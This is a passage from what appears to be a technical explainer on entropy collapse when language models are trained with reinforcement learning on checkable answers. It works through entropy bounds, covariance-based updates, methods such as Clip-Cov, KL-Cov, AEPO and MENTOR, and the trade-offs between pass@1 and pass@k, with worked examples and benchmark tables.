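(This is the version in the paper's appendix. The main text has $(K+M)/K$ inside the logarithm, which doesn't follow from the formula for $H^*$.) The difference is positive whenever $c_1$ is at least $K/(K+M)$, the reward for choosing uniformly, and it is smaller when there are more correct answers. With 1,000 possible answers, raising the reward from 50 to 90 per cent lowers the maximum entropy by 4.5 bits if one answer is correct, 3.2 bits if ten are and 1.8 bits if 100 are.

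The theorem gives an upper limit, and a trained model can be far below it. A model that always gives the same correct answer gets the full reward but has no entropy, however many other correct answers exist. Jiang and colleagues also claim that training ends with the most varied of the optimal policies, but their proof assumes that the policy has maximum entropy.

Cui and colleagues explain what happens during training itself. The model computes a number for each action, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. In a simplified model with a separate logit for every state and action, a policy-gradient update with step size $\eta$ changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi(a|s)A(s,a)$, where $A$ is the advantage. The change in entropy is then approximately

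$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a|s),\; \pi(a|s)A(s,a)\big).$$

Entropy falls when the update increases the probability of actions that were already likely. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and the first two are right. If the advantage is the reward minus its average of 0.8, the right answers have an advantage of 0.2 and the wrong one has −0.8. With a step size of 1, the logits change by 0.12, 0.04 and −0.16, and the new probabilities are 64.1, 19.7 and 16.2 per cent. The second answer becomes less likely even though it is right, and entropy falls from 1.37 to 1.30 bits.

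A natural-gradient update changes each logit by $\eta A(s,a)$ instead, so the two right answers would keep their three-to-one ratio. Cui and colleagues note that this method usually requires too much computation to be practical for language models.

Reinforcing the right answer can also raise entropy. If a model gives that answer 10 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, reinforcement makes the choice more even until both reach 50 per cent. Cui and colleagues found a lower covariance on hard problems than on easy ones, but the average stayed positive throughout training. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the measured covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves.

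The training algorithm's limits on probability changes also affect entropy. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20 per cent relative to the policy that produced the data, so a token that starts at 1 per cent is reinforced only until it reaches 1.2 per cent. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing this upper limit raised entropy, and removing the corresponding lower limit reduced it.

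### The fitted relation between reward and entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Without any measure to preserve entropy, accuracy $R$ on test problems closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $H$ is the average entropy per token on training problems, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. At zero entropy the accuracy is $b - a$, which they interpret as a ceiling. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, accuracy would be 16 per cent at 1 nat, 37 per cent at half a nat and 50 per cent at zero.

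On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Cui and colleagues used only the first 36 steps to predict the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of about one percentage point. Three different algorithms gave the same curve, but its constants changed with model size and training data.

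This curve shows the entropy and accuracy measured during training, not the greatest entropy possible at each accuracy. Entropy falls and accuracy rises as training continues, so a close fit doesn't show that one causes the other. Cui and colleagues also say the relation may not be universal, because other researchers found different patterns with other models or with data from other policies.

Their remedy provides better evidence that losing entropy does harm. They first tried an ordinary entropy bonus. Small weights had little effect, a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode, and a weight of 0.005 kept it stable without improving accuracy. They then found that a few tokens contributed far more than the rest to the covariance. The top 0.02 per cent averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

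Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these high-covariance tokens out of the update. KL-Cov keeps them but penalizes large changes in their probabilities. When entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. KL-Cov raised average accuracy across the seven reported benchmarks from 39.1 to 41.1 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.2 to 51.6 per cent on the 32-billion-parameter one. The KL-Cov models had higher entropy and higher accuracy than those trained with plain GRPO, so the fitted ceiling doesn't limit what training can achieve.

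### Steering entropy to a chosen level

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov have settings that raise or lower entropy, but the designer can't specify a value. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrary Entropy Policy Optimization Breaks The Exploration Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, make the entropy itself the setting, as soft actor-critic does. Their method, AEPO, adds a second term to the GRPO update. In each round, it does the following:

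1. Compare the model's current entropy with the target.
2. Sample extra answers at a temperature of 1.2 if entropy is too low, or 0.8 if it is too high.
3. Reinforce only the extra answers that are correct.

Temperature here means the number that divides the logits before sampling, not the weight on entropy. If three tokens have probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, a temperature of 1.2 changes them to about 74, 18 and 7 per cent. A temperature of 0.8 changes them to about 87, 11 and 3 per cent. The higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, so the extra answers include more of the correct solutions that the model rarely produces.

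Wang and colleagues prove that, for single-token answers, sampling at a temperature slightly above 1 counteracts a fall in entropy. In their experiments entropy stayed close to the chosen targets, though the proof doesn't guarantee that it will reach them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year.

| Training | Average of seven benchmarks | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
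|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6 | 32.1 | 11.0 |
| AEPO, target 0.25 | 53.0 | 37.9 | 11.3 |
| AEPO, target 0.50 | 53.9 | 36.4 | 12.6 |
| AEPO, target 0.75 | 53.5 | 33.6 | 15.1 |
| AEPO, target 1.00 | 53.1 | 33.2 | 15.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that moderate entropy is best. The evidence for a particular optimum is weak, because the averages for the four targets differ by less than one point and the two AIME sets show opposite trends. The gain over GRPO is somewhat clearer. When Wang and colleagues sampled the extra answers at the normal temperature, entropy collapsed and the average fell to 51.3, so the gain doesn't come simply from training on more correct answers.

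### One attempt against many

Researchers often measure accuracy as pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For a single problem, pass@k rises whenever $p$, the chance of success in one attempt, rises. Less varied answers therefore can't lower pass@k on that problem unless they also lower $p$. Pass@k and $p$ can move in opposite directions only when we average them over several problems.

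*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) represents this with strategies that a model uses across problems. Suppose strategy A always solves an easy problem but never a hard one, while strategy B solves the hard problem 20 per cent of the time and never the easy one. A model that uses each strategy half the time solves the easy problem with probability 50 per cent and the hard one with probability 10 per cent. Strategy A earns more reward on average, so training might raise its share to 90 per cent. The model would then solve the easy problem 90 per cent of the time and the hard one 2 per cent of the time.

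| Attempts per problem | Average success before training | Average success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 46% |
| 2 | 47% | 51% |
| 3 | 57% | 53% |
| 10 | 83% | 59% |
| 100 | 100% | 93% |

After training, one attempt is usually enough for the easy problem, so more attempts hardly help, but the hard problem needs many more than before. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves that, once strategies are specialized enough, every update that raises pass@1 lowers success on some problem. If success falls on the hardest problems, the original model overtakes the trained one given enough attempts. The theorem applies to a model that uses the same mix of strategies for every problem, so a language model that learned to recognize which strategy a problem needs could improve on both the easy and the hard problem.

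Training for pass@k directly can have the opposite effect. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that such training gives more weight to problems with rare correct answers. The weight is proportional to $(1-p)^{k-1}$, so with ten attempts the hard problem above initially counts about 200 times as much as the easy one. If the model raised the share of strategy B to 70 per cent, pass@10 would rise from 83 to 88 per cent, but pass@1 would fall from 30 to 22 per cent. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also attributes such losses to this weighting, because the problems that gain weight may need changes to the model that make it worse at others.

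Wang and colleagues found the first pattern with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, again in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.9 | 80.0 | 5.3 | 73.3 |
| GRPO | 17.1 | 73.3 | 7.6 | 63.3 |
| AEPO | 17.5 | 83.3 | 11.4 | 73.3 |

They argue from these results that AEPO can expand what a model can solve. But the AEPO-trained model solved only one more of the 30 AIME 2024 problems than the untrained model, and it stayed two to four points below the untrained model on two larger benchmarks with 128 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AEPO avoids much of GRPO's loss than that it teaches the model to solve new problems.

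### Varied wording and varied solutions

Entropy per token doesn't show whether a model can solve a problem in several ways. Suppose one model chooses equally between two methods and among eight wordings of each, while another always uses the same method but chooses equally among 16 wordings. Both have 4 bits of entropy over whole answers, but if the second model's only method fails on a new problem, varying the wording won't help.

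*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, variety among right answers, variety among wrong ones, and variety among successful strategies. A fall in total entropy may be harmless if the model is only giving fewer kinds of wrong answer. Counting strategies is harder than measuring entropy because someone has to judge which solutions are really different. The checking program can't do this because it examines only the final answer, and it may accept one that the model reached by faulty reasoning.

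Jiang and colleagues focus on the tokens where a solution can change direction. Their method, MENTOR, lets a stronger model influence the next token in proportion to the trained model's uncertainty, up to full control at the most uncertain 5 per cent of tokens. The trained model chooses most other tokens itself. On Qwen2.5-7B, MENTOR averaged 46.7 per cent accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 42.8 per cent for both an improved version of GRPO and a method that trained on the stronger model's complete solutions.

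The trained model adopted useful words from the expert, such as "verify", but not its frequent "okay" and "wait". Its success rate within 32 attempts also rose, which suggests that more than its wording changed. However, MENTOR brings in knowledge from another model, so its results don't show how much variety the original model could have kept by itself.

### Putting the floor on reward

Most of these methods control entropy as an indirect way to improve accuracy. One method compared in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adjusts an entropy bonus to keep entropy above 0.37, its level before training. This sets a minimum for entropy but not for accuracy, which can still fall. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, reports a run in which Clip-Cov improved results early on but answer length later collapsed. In other runs,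 low entropy accompanied useful improvement.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) puts the constraint on quality instead. It first considers the related problem of staying as close as possible to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ while earning at least as much reward as a conventionally trained model. The solution has the same exponential form as the one for paths through a network, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the reference random walk. Equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If one of two correct answers is nine times as likely as the other under the reference model, it is also nine times as likely under the solution, whereas maximizing entropy would make them equally likely.

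Maximizing entropy over all possible texts would cause another problem, because nearly all of them are nonsense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ texts of 100 tokens. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a floor of 90 per cent would let the model produce random text in the other 10 per cent of its answers, adding about 166 bits of entropy. A useful version must either restrict which answers count or measure variety over strategies rather than texts.

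In the example with two strategies, suppose the average success rate on single attempts must be at least 38 per cent. The most varied mix that meets this floor uses strategy A 70 per cent of the time. The success rate within ten attempts is then 73 per cent, compared with 59 per cent after the training described above. But the chance of solving the hard problem in one attempt still falls from 10 to 6 per cent, because the floor applies only to the average over both problems.
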